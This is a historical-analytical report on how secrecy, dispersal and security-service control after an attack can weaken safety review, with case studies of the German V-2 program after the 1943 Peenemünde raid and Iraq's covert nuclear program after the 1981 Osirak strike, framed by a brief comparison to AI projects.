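# Secrecy and security-service control after an attack: effects on safety review in weapons programs and AI projects

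## What safety review is and how an attack could weaken it

Safety review means finding dangers in a technical project and delaying or stopping the project if a danger is serious enough. It depends on people who know enough to spot a mistake and can report it without ruining themselves. Nuclear and missile programs need such people, as do companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

When an enemy bombs or sabotages a state's weapons program, the leaders may rebuild it at hidden sites and give the army, the police or an intelligence service power over it, to keep out spies and survive another attack. These measures could also remove the people who would have caught the program's dangerous errors. The same could happen in AI projects, since some strategists propose that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

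### The parts of safety review

Internal dissent means objections by staff to their superiors, to other authorities or to the public. An engineer dissents when she tells her director that a rocket engine needs another month of tests, and also when she takes the same worry to a newspaper after the director ignores her.

Independent safety staff are paid to look for hazards and do not report to the managers responsible for output. An example is a radiation officer who can close a laboratory and whose boss has no production target. Dissenters and safety staff together carry out internal safety review, the checks inside a project that can find a danger and hold up work because of it.

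Outside scrutiny is examination by people the project does not control, such as inspectors, legislators, scientists and journalists. In AI, it also includes external evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety claims. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides this kind of scrutiny through its regular public updates on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites those updates as a sign that governments increasingly accept the public's interest in nuclear safety.

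### What leaders do to protect a program

Dispersal means spreading a program over several sites so that one attack cannot destroy it. The military case for it is strong. In June 1967 the Egyptian air force had parked most of its aircraft wing-tip to wing-tip, and Israel destroyed nearly all of them in the first hours of the war. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz. A nuclear program with a single vital plant runs the same risk. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq and Syria each had one such plant when Israel struck them, whereas Iran's many facilities lowered the odds that a raid would work. But dispersal is likely to weaken safety, because a hazard specialist who used to walk from one workshop to the next must now cover several towns.

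Compartmentation means dividing secret work so that each person learns only what the assigned task requires. This limits a spy in one workshop to betraying that workshop's secrets, but serious accidents often begin with interactions between the work of different workshops. The sociologist Charles Perrow, on whose theory Sagan builds, held that large organisations will sooner or later have serious accidents if their systems contain many unplanned interactions and leave little slack between steps. Someone who knows only one component cannot foresee how it will interact with another he has never heard of. Sagan deduces from theory that secret, tightly compartmented weapons programs will not monitor safety thoroughly, and he supports this with a handful of examples.

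Security-service control means that an intelligence, police or military security body has authority over a program's staff, information or management. The service may only vet recruits and guard the gate, or it may choose the managers and set the deadlines. Sagan's closest evidence is about ordinary soldiers. In the 1970s the officers who ran China's missile forces kept asking for more missiles but did little to protect the ones they had, until Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's report in 1975 that recommended deception measures. Camouflage and cave basing followed. The correction came from outside the missile forces, even though the problem was one of military security. Missile troops are not secret police, however, so this is only weak evidence about security services.

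### From the attack to the missed error

In the proposed chain of events, leaders conclude after a successful attack that the enemy knew where to aim. They fear that an insider told the enemy and that there will be another attack. They therefore disperse the work, let fewer people know about each part of it, and give security officers a say in who stays. To these officers, an engineer's request for delay looks like help for the enemy, and a question about another section looks like spying. Engineers learn to keep quiet, so an error that a colleague might once have caught in a week is found months later, through an accident, or never.

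Research on organisations gives some support to the middle of this chain. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, reviewed studies of individuals, groups and organisations under stress. They proposed that a threat to vital interests narrows the information people take in and moves control up the hierarchy. Their theory predicts that a group will rally to its leaders and play down dissenting opinions if it blames an outside enemy and expects to win. If the group blames its own failings or expects to lose, the theory predicts less cohesion and more dissent. A bombing raid seems to fit the first case. Sabotage with inside help is harder to place, because the leaders may blame both the enemy and their own people.

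The theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Much of the evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and Staw and colleagues called their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. They also did not claim that rigidity always does harm, since falling back on a proven routine can be right when circumstances have changed only a little. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that four decades of follow-up work had often strayed from the theory's core arguments and had still not established which threats set off the effect. Training may also reduce the effect, and *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests one remedy is crew resource management, the method airlines use to teach junior crew to challenge a captain. An attack may therefore make people in a program less likely to raise concerns, but that outcome is not inevitable.

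The last link, where errors stay hidden, can occur without a spy scare. Sagan argues that leaders gain by blaming accidents on the lowest operator, since firing him costs less than changing the procedure, and that operators who know this avoid reporting incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which had not been attacked, rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. Someone then altered the evidence to keep the investigation after the crisis from revealing this to higher authorities.

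### Safeguards and safety

Fear of a second strike also turns leaders against foreign inspectors, because an inspector's notes contain much of what an attacker would want to know. Vaynman and a co-author argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state. Their cases include Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack presumably makes such agreements harder to reach, since the danger is no longer hypothetical.

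Safeguards inspections have a different purpose from safety inspections. In a safeguards inspection, the IAEA checks that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the formal objective as the timely detection of such diversion and its deterrence through the risk of early detection. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe safeguards as essentially a system for verifying that a state keeps its undertakings, and IAEA (2015) material refers to credible assurances that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These inspections don't assess the risk of accidents, so a reactor could pass every one with a dangerous fault in its cooling system. Nuclear security, which guards against theft and sabotage, is also a separate field, though speakers at an International Nuclear Safety Group forum stressed its links with safety (World Nuclear News,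 *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*, 2019).

Still, a program that expels safeguards inspectors loses technically trained outsiders who are not on its payroll, who enter its buildings, and who may notice a safety hazard they did not come to look for. Inspectors also confirm that a site exists and what work goes on there, which other outsiders need to know before they can ask whether the work is safe. After an attack, leaders can argue for shutting inspectors out on the grounds that safeguards do not prevent bombing. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA safeguards.

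### Does secrecy harm technical work by itself?

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth professor and former chairman of the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy makes some errors harder to correct. He took his title from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr and his method from the philosopher Karl Popper, who described science as trial and the elimination of error. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, the two sides argue over a cherished error in meetings and journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes political, and the side with more political strength wins. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor usually has to win support outside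 the hierarchy first and can't do so in secret.

Applied to safety, the argument implies that a design flaw becomes a cherished error once an important manager has staked his reputation on the design. Kantrowitz added that secrecy corrupts. He said that President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information amounted to ordering criminals not to conceal their crimes, because it forbade officials to classify anything in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error.

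He thought that secret bureaucracies often overrate even their own codes. Sagan describes a case that fits. The Soviet navy left many messages unencrypted on a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk because it assumed no American could reach it. It also put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine found and tapped the cable, and the Soviet General Staff kept using it until a spy told Moscow about the tap.

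Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy can work for a short time in an emergency, when a new organisation recruits people whose habits come from open science and who will not tolerate its abuse. The corruption takes time to spread. He was writing about long peacetime rivalry, whereas a program that has just been bombed is in an emergency. On his account, the damage should grow over the years and come sooner where the staff never worked in the open.

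His essay offers little evidence. He conceded that researchers, himself included, start with a bias toward openness, and he was mainly concerned with the pace of military technology and hardly considered accidents. His argument also does not explain why private companies that develop products in secret often do well. But Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, shared his view. In *Secrecy in Science*, Teller (1987) also invoked Bohr to argue that science thrives on openness.

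The main reply is that some true knowledge is dangerous to share. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. He also noted that the better a defender identifies his own greatest weaknesses, the more useful the findings are to an attacker. This applies to safety review because a good hazard report on a weapons plant is also a guide to sabotaging it. Bostrom quoted Kantrowitz with some sympathy and agreed that outsiders have reason to distrust insiders who demand secrecy, but he did not settle which consideration should take priority.

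The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Bostrom's examples justify keeping a blueprint out of print, but not withholding it from a safety engineer who holds a clearance or hiding a test's health effects from the people living downwind. *Security Classification of Information* suggests in its discussion of fallout that the US Atomic Energy Commission probably lost much of its credibility with the public through unnecessary secrecy about weapon tests in the 1950s and 1960s. It is still disputed whether reviewers inside a secret program can do the work of outside critics.

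### Rival explanations and the choice of cases

Haste alone can cause silence and accidents, so finding them after an attack does not prove that the attack caused them. The haste may come from a deadline set before the attack. Sagan reports two cases of haste in nuclear programs that no foreign power had bombed. In 1961 France rushed a nuclear test in Algeria to keep the device from rebellious units. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired eight hundred kilometres across China because he believed the program needed a public success. Sagan thinks Nie understood the risk.

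War could also weaken review, since it brings its own censorship and shortages. Many of the strikes that Fuhrmann lists took place during wars, including the Allied raids on the heavy water plant in occupied Norway and the attacks by Iran and Iraq on each other's reactors in the 1980s. Even Israel's surprise raid on Iraq in 1981 doesn't clearly separate the effects of an attack from those of war, because Iraq was at war with Iran at the time.

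Dictatorship also makes it harder to isolate an attack's effect on safety review. Every strike Fuhrmann found against a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one, and dictators punish objectors in peacetime too. But dictatorship cannot fully explain weak oversight, because Sagan reports that political leaders in democratic India did not thoroughly supervise their nuclear weapons complex either.

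Secrecy can also predate an attack. Most recent nuclear programs were covert from the start, for fear of the diplomatic consequences. South Africa's was one, and its engineers judged that the design of their first, untested device could not meet the safety standards then being prepared. Secrecy had hindered testing, but the program's own staff still found the fault. The best evidence that an attack weakens safety review through secrecy and security-service control would be a program whose staff could object before the attack but not afterwards, while the deadline and the government stayed the same.

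No case on record is that clean, so the cases have to be chosen to compensate. Fuhrmann, writing before the 2025 strikes on Iran, counted more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states had targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq and Iran come from that group. Syria is left out because its government bulldozed the remains of the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and there is no known rebuilt program to study. The German rocket program was not nuclear, but it was dispersed and came under growing security-service control after Peenemünde was bombed in 1943. The Soviet and American nuclear weapons programs serve as comparisons because both were secret, neither had been bombed, and only the American one belonged to a democracy.

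A handful of cases picked in this way can show how review breaks down or survives, but not how often it does either. They also leave a gap that matters for AI, because the closest thing to an attack on a democracy's nuclear program is Iraq's 1991 Scud missile salvo at Israel's Dimona plant, and those missiles landed far from the plant.

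## The German rocket program after the bombing of Peenemünde, 1943–1945

The V-2 was the world's first large ballistic missile. The German army developed it as the A-4 at Peenemünde, a secret base on the Baltic island of Usedom. General Walter Dornberger ran the program for the army, and Wernher von Braun was its technical director. After British bombers struck the base in August 1943, production moved into tunnels that concentration camp prisoners had to dig. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, gained power over the program.

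The raid can explain only part of the harm, because the haste, the secrecy and the use of prisoners all began before it, although the sequence of events seems to fit the proposed causal chain closely. Most V-2 defects also threatened the weapon's usefulness more than the people who built it. Still, how engineers handled these defects shows whether anyone could delay production because of a fault, and internal safety review depends on that ability.

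### Before the raid

The missile made its first successful flight on 3 October 1942. With the war going badly for Germany, Hitler soon approved production although the design was still immature, according to the historian Michael Neufeld in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*. Albert Speer's Armaments Ministry put an engineer, Gerhard Degenkolb, in charge of organising production. In April 1943 he replaced the existing plan, under which output would reach at most 300 missiles a month by September 1944, with a more ambitious one. Petersen's study of the Peenemünde staff, *Engineering Consent* (2005), found that at that point the production drawings were missing or in disorder, the parts lists were at best half finished, and test launches still gave inconsistent results.

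The engineers objected loudly to Degenkolb's schedule. Walter Thiel, who ran engine development, complained that Degenkolb did not understand how complex the engine was, and he threatened to leave for a university. Nobody punished him or the others, but their dissent did not change the schedule, because von Braun told staff in a 30 April circular that Degenkolb's plan was the only valid one and that everyone had to support it.

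British intelligence had reached a similar view seven weeks before the raid. The *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943), in German History in Documents and Images, identified controlling the rocket in flight as the main trouble. The technical staff would probably have preferred to wait until at least the following year, but Hitler reportedly wanted to use the weapon within months.

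The decision to use camp prisoners also came before the raid. On 12 April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, Peenemünde's production chief, visited an aircraft factory that used them, and he then recommended them for the V-2. Labour was scarce, but Petersen shows that secrecy was also a reason. Foreign forced workers sometimes went home on leave and could talk, whereas camp prisoners had no contact with the outside world. The first 200 arrived on 17 June, and on 4 August army and ministry officials agreed on a formal plan to build the missile with prisoner labour. Petersen found no protest against the use of prisoners among the staff who had fought the schedule. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the engineers blamed Hitler, Himmler and the SS after the war, but historians have since found Rudolph's memorandum recommending prisoner labour.

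The SS had already tried to take over. In the spring of 1943 its chief, Heinrich Himmler, accused the base's military commander, Leo Zanssen, of belonging to an anti-Nazi Catholic group and ordered his removal. Dornberger investigated and eventually cleared Zanssen. Petersen thinks the affair made the staff more careful about how they behaved.

### The raid and the move underground

On the night of 17–18 August 1943 the Royal Air Force sent 597 aircraft against Peenemünde and lost 40 bombers, according to the RAF Museum's notes to *Vertical reconnaissance photograph of bomb damage to Peenemunde, August 1943*. Many bombs missed their targets. Petersen writes that the raid killed 500 to 600 foreign workers in a fenced camp without shelters and 178 people in the staff housing estate. Thiel died with his whole family. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial, in *The Bombing of Peenemünde*, counts 18 concentration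 camp prisoners among the dead.

The assembly hall suffered only minor damage, but Hitler and his circle now believed that the enemy had discovered the program. Allied aircraft had also hit the two other main assembly sites that summer, but the British did not know that the Friedrichshafen plant was part of the V-2 program, and the Americans had bombed Wiener Neustadt to stop aircraft production. The leaders' alarm about a leak therefore went beyond the evidence.

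Within a week Himmler persuaded Hitler to move production to a bombproof site and to staff the assembly lines entirely with camp prisoners, again for secrecy. Hitler also wanted to move development to an SS camp at Blizna in occupied Poland, but the Peenemünde managers resisted. At a meeting on 25 August they decided that the technical work had to stay at or near the base, and in the end only the test launches moved to Blizna.

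The leaders chose to put the factory in a fuel depot in tunnels under Kohnstein mountain, near Nordhausen in central Germany. The depot was nearly complete, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *Rocket Production is Moved from Peenemünde to Kohnstein Mountain*. The first 107 prisoners arrived on 28 August to enlarge the tunnels. Their camp, Dora, began as an outpost of the Buchenwald concentration camp and in October 1944 became the centre of a separate camp system, Mittelbau. The ministry set up a state-owned company, Mittelwerk, to assemble the missiles.

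Himmler's representative on the project was Hans Kammler, an SS general and engineer who had overseen the construction of the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Historians disagree about how much influence he had. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes him as the decisive personality throughout the camp's history, although the company never formally left the ministry's control. Petersen stresses the limits of SS power. The only SS officer on Mittelwerk's board was the camp commandant, Otto Förschner, who handled security and had no real say in running the factory. But Kammler gave a civilian engineer he trusted, Albin Sawatzki, full authority inside the tunnels. The two accounts are compatible because the SS and the civilian managers controlled different tasks. The SS controlled construction, the supply of prisoners and security, while civilian managers controlled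 assembly and the prisoners' work on the line.

### Finding and correcting defects

Dornberger had wanted to keep the whole program in one place. After the raid, the designers worked at Peenemünde, the launch crews in Poland, and the assembly workers in tunnels hundreds of kilometres from both. This dispersal should have made faults harder to trace, but many people moved with the machines. In November 1943 Speer ordered Peenemünde to give up at least a fifth of its skilled staff, about 1,145 people, and 733 had left by mid-December. Dornberger later said that a former Peenemünde engineer headed nearly every working group in the tunnel factory. These engineers knew the designers personally, which must have offset some of the effect of the distance.

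Before the raid, the program had also created a quality control division of about fifty engineers, who tested assemblies in the factory and checked that suppliers made the required design changes. The division's main office moved to Mittelwerk in May 1944, but its head, Hans Lindenberg, still answered to von Braun and not to the factory's managers. In that respect the division resembled independent safety staff, but its independence was limited because von Braun himself was under pressure to deliver missiles quickly.

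In a circular of February 1944 he promised to support any inspector who rejected useless or faulty items, even if this set back production quotas. But he also warned that he would call to account anyone who frivolously ignored the demands of production or could not explain a shortfall.

The first missiles left the assembly line on New Year's Eve 1943 and were so flawed that they were sent back almost immediately. The factory produced 253 in May 1944. Technical problems then reduced output through the summer, and the factory did not begin producing 600 to 700 a month until September.

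One of the hardest faults to cure was the "air burst", in which a missile broke up on its way down. Petersen explains that friction with the air heated and weakened the outer skin, which then tore off the body. The engineers needed months to solve this and succeeded only in late 1944, when the factory was already producing in quantity. The fault lay in the design, so the move probably did not cause it. The decision to mass-produce an immature missile, made before the raid, explains the trouble better. Moving the launches may even have helped to expose the fault, because test rockets from Peenemünde fell into the Baltic, while those fired inland from Blizna could leave wreckage on the ground.

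The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says the early missiles were of poor quality and often failed, but gives no failure rate. Even a reliable rate would not show whether the move made the V-2 worse, because there was little or no earlier factory output to compare it with. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial says series production began in the early summer of 1943, while Petersen says the raid came just before mass production was due to begin at Peenemünde.

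### Arrests and executions

Security at the new factory was much heavier than in a normal design office. The Gestapo (the secret police) and the SD (the SS intelligence service) ran informers inside the tunnels. In the first months, staff from Peenemünde had to attend several days of instruction on secrecy, espionage and sabotage before they started work. Degenkolb's company rules of December 1943 encouraged every employee to look for improvements, but they also made disrupting ongoing work grounds for dismissal. An engineer who wanted to stop the line over a suspected fault could not be sure which rule his managers would apply.

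In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun and his colleagues Klaus Riedel and Helmut Gröttrup. An informer had reported them for regretting that they were not working on a spaceship and for saying that the war was going badly. Neufeld writes that von Braun allegedly made his remarks while drunk at a party. Von Braun spent ten days in custody, until Dornberger and Speer secured his release by arguing that the V-2 program could not do without him.

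None of the alleged remarks concerned a defect or a request for delay. Himmler had summoned von Braun to his headquarters the month before and wanted to bring the missile program under Kammler, so the arrest may have been part of a power struggle. It must still have taught other engineers to watch what they said. Petersen notes that von Braun lived under the threat of another arrest until the end of the war, and thinks it unreasonable to expect von Braun to have protested openly against slave labour after that. But the arrest did not stop technical criticism. On 12 April, von Braun discussed with Sawatzki at the factory how hard it was to turn custom-made test equipment into parts that workers could mass-produce and install easily.

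Prisoners had no patrons to rescue them. The SS publicly hanged more than 200 for suspected sabotage, according to Liberation Route Europe's *Mittelbau-Dora Memorial*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum adds that the proof was often slight and that sabotage does not appear to explain the V-2's frequent failures. The SS therefore probably hanged some prisoners for faults caused by the design or by rushed production. A prisoner who noticed a bad weld had good reason to keep quiet, since reporting it could bring suspicion on him. The quality control division also endangered prisoners, because its duties included removing foreign workers it considered poorly qualified, and most prisoners who lost their place on the assembly line died on SS construction sites.

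The executions peaked in March 1945, after about 20 Soviet prisoners tried to break out of the camp jail. The SS hanged 57 Soviet prisoners two days after the attempt and 30 more on each of two other days later that month. The Museum holds Helmut Bischoff, the program's head of security, largely responsible. He effectively reported to Kammler.

### Which deaths the raid explains

Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 of the 60,000 people the SS sent to the Mittelbau camps died. The historian Jens-Christian Wagner puts the toll at over 20,000. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of the deaths to the V-2 and most of the others to a separate program of underground aircraft factories. His V-2 figure leaves out prisoners who died elsewhere in the missile program, including at Peenemünde. The missile killed slightly more than 5,000 people on the Allied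 side, so about twice as many died making it.

About 3,000 prisoners died at Dora in the first winter, and the SS shipped another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where nearly all of them died. This is the raid's clearest effect, because without it these men would not have been digging a missile factory out of a mountain that autumn. But the raid did not determine their living conditions. Kammler gave barracks a low priority because building them would have taken labour from the tunnels, so thousands of prisoners slept underground next to the blasting. Karl Kahr, the camp's SS doctor, testified in 1947 that the pace of the work was one of the main causes of exhaustion and accidents. He blamed the civilian staff, the prisoner overseers and the SS equally, though as an SS officer he had an interest in spreading the blame.

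The death rate fell sharply in the spring of 1944, when the main tunnelling ended and the prisoners moved into barracks, although the factory was still underground and secret and the SS still ran the camp. In the same months Kammler started new tunnels nearby, and several thousand more prisoners died in the subcamps that supplied the labour. This suggests that hurried excavation by prisoners whom the SS considered expendable killed far more people than secrecy or the underground site did by itself.

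Forced labour was already deadly before the raid. SS guards at Peenemünde beat and shot unskilled prisoners, and Petersen found that construction managers there hardly considered safety precautions for unskilled forced workers. Skilled prisoners fared better at both Peenemünde and Mittelwerk because they were hard to replace. Willibald Feier, an engineer who moved from Peenemünde to Mittelwerk, recalled that he and other civilians had asked the SS guards to reduce the death rate because new workers took time to train.

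The managers knew how many prisoners were dying. Two former Peenemünde engineers ran the factory's labour office and received daily reports of new arrivals and deaths, which they used to request more prisoners.

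## Iraq's nuclear program after the 1981 Osirak raid

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French engineers were finishing at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and instead set out to enrich uranium in secret, at first through an office hidden inside its civilian atomic energy commission. The work later passed to a military-industry ministry under Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein.

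Iraq hid its nuclear work after the raid, but it is hard to tell whether the secrecy made the work more dangerous, because the secret police had already frightened the scientists before the raid and the country was at war with Iran until 1988. The best evidence of harm concerns wasted effort and failures that managers hid from Saddam, while there is little evidence about accidents.

### What outsiders could see before the raid

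In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), the journalist Steve Coll counts 150 French specialists working at Tuwaitha shortly before the raid. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that French technicians filed daily reports and that the contract let them inspect the site until 1989. IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks, probably with cameras watching the reactor pool between visits. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times under this monitoring.

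France had also taken precautions that it could not disclose. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) describes a declassified American cable about a July 1980 meeting in Paris, where a French official told US diplomats that his government had secretly altered the uranium bound for Iraq to make it useless for weapons.

The inspectors would not have been looking for accident hazards, but the French engineers had to make the reactor work. Mahdi Obeidi, who later led Iraq's centrifuge program, recalled in his memoir that the aluminium pipes leading to the reactor had flaws that would have cost about $25 million to repair. Engineers who worked at the plant every day could hardly have missed these flaws for long.

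Some of this oversight existed only on paper, because the reactor had not started up and so Iraq and the IAEA had not yet settled the detailed inspection arrangements. Iraq had also kept IAEA inspectors away for a few months after an earlier air attack on Tuwaitha, arguing that the plant was unstable and unsafe for visitors. Iranian aircraft had bombed the site in the first days of the Iran–Iraq War, as a CIA bulletin of 1 October 1980 in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) shows. They hit only secondary buildings, according to a CIA report that USC Dornsife quotes. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

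### Arrests before the raid

In April 1979 Israeli agents blew up parts for the Osirak reactor in a warehouse on the French coast. Iraq's secret police suspected an inside job. Coll describes how this affected two senior physicists at Tuwaitha, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar. Jafar later ran the weapons program.

The police arrested Shahristani in December 1979 for his contacts with Shia activists, whom the regime feared after the revolution in Iran. But the interrogators who tortured him kept asking about the sabotage. They had decided that Jafar was the traitor because he had studied in England and his father had served the old monarchy, and they offered to free Shahristani if he would say so. Neither man had anything to do with the explosion, and Shahristani refused.

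Jafar wrote to Saddam twice on his friend's behalf, warning that the arrest would damage the nuclear program. He also raised the case with officials at Tuwaitha, who told him only that the ruling Baath Party had instructed them not to interfere in secret police affairs. In January 1980 the Mukhabarat, the main intelligence service, arrested Jafar too. Coll thinks his letters to Saddam were very probably the reason.

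In June 1980, a year before the Israeli raid, the head of the Mukhabarat, Saddam's half-brother Barzan Ibrahim al-Tikriti, told Jafar that the president wanted him to build a nuclear weapon. Jafar, under house arrest, began to read about the Manhattan Project. Barzan asked the same of Shahristani, who answered that such a weapon might not serve his country. Shahristani refused again after the raid, and guards took him back to prison to serve a life sentence in solitary confinement.

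Much of this account rests on what Jafar and Shahristani remembered decades later, and Jafar had reason to stress how reluctantly he began. But if it is broadly right, the staff at Tuwaitha had lost most of their freedom to object well before June 1981. Dictatorship and fear of Iran explain most of that loss. The 1979 sabotage added to it by leading the police to suspect a traitor inside the program, which largely fits the proposed chain of events.

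The raid itself had a different effect on morale. Imad Khadduri, another Tuwaitha scientist, remembered a strong wish for revenge, and Coll quotes a colleague who compared the loss to the murder of a child. Jafar, by his own account, vowed to help create a new program. In September 1981 Barzan took him to Saddam, who told Barzan to give Jafar whatever he asked for. The scientists' reaction is what Staw and colleagues would expect from a group that blames an outside enemy. It probably also made objections harder to voice, since a scientist who doubted the new program would have had to oppose his angry colleagues as well as the police.

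### From a covert office to Kamel's ministry

The Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-sponsored team, investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion. According to the group's *Nuclear*, Iraq's atomic energy commission set up an Office of Studies and Development in January 1982 to work on uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a very high share. The office drew most of its staff, no more than several hundred people, from the commission. Late in 1982 the office became Office 3000.

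Jafar headed the office, and for more than five years the covert program remained civilian. Kamel's authority over it then grew in steps. In April 1987 he set up a project to study what Iraq would need to start building nuclear weapons. That August, Obeidi's group in Office 3000 moved from Tuwaitha to Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. The group answered directly to Kamel and began work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In November 1988 the rest of Office 3000 moved to Kamel's new Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization. In January 1989 the office, still under Jafar, took the cover name Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3).

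The transfer to the ministry came more than seven years after the raid, whereas Himmler had won Hitler over within a week of the bombing of Peenemünde. If fear of another strike had been Saddam's main reason for the transfer, he would presumably have made it soon after the raid.

A missed promise better explains the timing of Kamel's appointment. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), an essay based on her book *Unclear Physics*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that in 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, which was Kamel's. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons program.

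The physicist David Albright (1997) gives two other versions of the 1987 split in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on Iraqi documents and his own part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. He writes that inspectors mostly attributed the split to a quarrel between Jafar and Obeidi and to a belief in Obeidi's group that Jafar's favoured method was too slow. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear official who later defected, told Albright that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that he could enrich uranium, failed to do so, and blamed Jafar for not supporting him. The versions differ on who was at fault, but all involve slow progress and rivalry.

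Kamel's ministry also had practical advantages by then. Iraq told inspectors that in 1988, when the work was moving from laboratories into large plants, it formally decided to build nuclear weapons. Kamel's arms suppliers also led Obeidi's group to German centrifuge experts.

The ministry produced arms, so the transfer counts more as military control than as security-service control. The Mukhabarat's power over the scientists predated the raid, going back to at least 1980, when Barzan was holding Jafar in a cell.

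### Hiding the plants

After the raid, Iraq chose two main ways to enrich uranium. Its first choice was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. Iraq put its main separation plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and buried the power lines to hide how much electricity it used. In late 1987 it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found the other. A Yugoslav firm built Tarmiya, but only Iraqis worked on Ash Sharqat.

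Reiter adds that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraq to disperse and disguise factories, mask their heat from reconnaissance, and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing. His main source is a book by the former UN weapons inspector Scott Ritter, so this is second-hand. Iraq also studied putting reactors underground. It gave up because of the cost, according to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists.

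A shortage of staff soon limited dispersal. Iraq had originally planned to fit out Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat at nearly the same time. By 1990 it had decided to finish Tarmiya first, because it could not train staff for two sites at once and had little housing at Ash Sharqat. Obeidi's group similarly moved a planned test hall to Rashdiya, partly to keep its key people in one place. The managers at Peenemünde had fought to keep their key people together in 1943. A shortage of specialists limits how far a program can disperse, which may also limit the harm that dispersal does to safety review.

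Iraq's precautions gave uneven protection. In the 1991 war, American and allied forces largely destroyed both Tarmiya and its supposed backup at Ash Sharqat from the air, but they never found Rashdiya.

Iraq kept admitting the IAEA's inspectors as part of the concealment. Jafar thought that Iraq should never have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. But he advised Saddam against leaving, since withdrawal would show the world what Iraq intended. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, according to a book by two journalists that Reiter quotes. Inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the new program grew elsewhere, so their scrutiny was confined to the part of the program that no longer mattered much.

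The deception seems to have worked on the CIA as well. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (June 1983), CIA analysts noted that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy and physical security, but they could not identify a weapons program, even though the covert office had opened seventeen months earlier.

### Secrecy among the scientists

It is less clear that secrecy isolated the scientists from one another. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid as a success, argued that it drove the program into several hidden facilities, which strained coordination between scientists and engineers and slowed the work. Reiter replied that Tamsett gave no examples and that compartmentation was already widespread under Saddam before the raid. He also pointed to a 1984 conference where a group of Iraqi nuclear physicists heard about progress on one of the secret enrichment methods.

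Albright's account contains one good example of compartmentation. In 1987 an Iraqi analyst wrote a plan for Tarmiya that assumed a stock of 1.7 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium, which would have given Iraq enough material for a first bomb sooner. The analyst later said that his superiors had given him the figure and that he did not know where the uranium would come from. Iraq held almost exactly that amount from Italy, under IAEA safeguards. He may have said this to protect himself, since using that stock would have broken Iraq's treaty obligations. If he was telling the truth, he had planned years of production around a supply he could not check.

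Isolation from foreign experts probably hid more errors. For a time, Obeidi's engineers could not understand why their first centrifuges would not reach the intended speed. They found the cause, spinning parts badly machined by Iraqi workshops, only after obtaining a sophisticated balancing machine from a German company. Open contact with foreign specialists might have revealed this much sooner, although Iraq's weak industry was also to blame.

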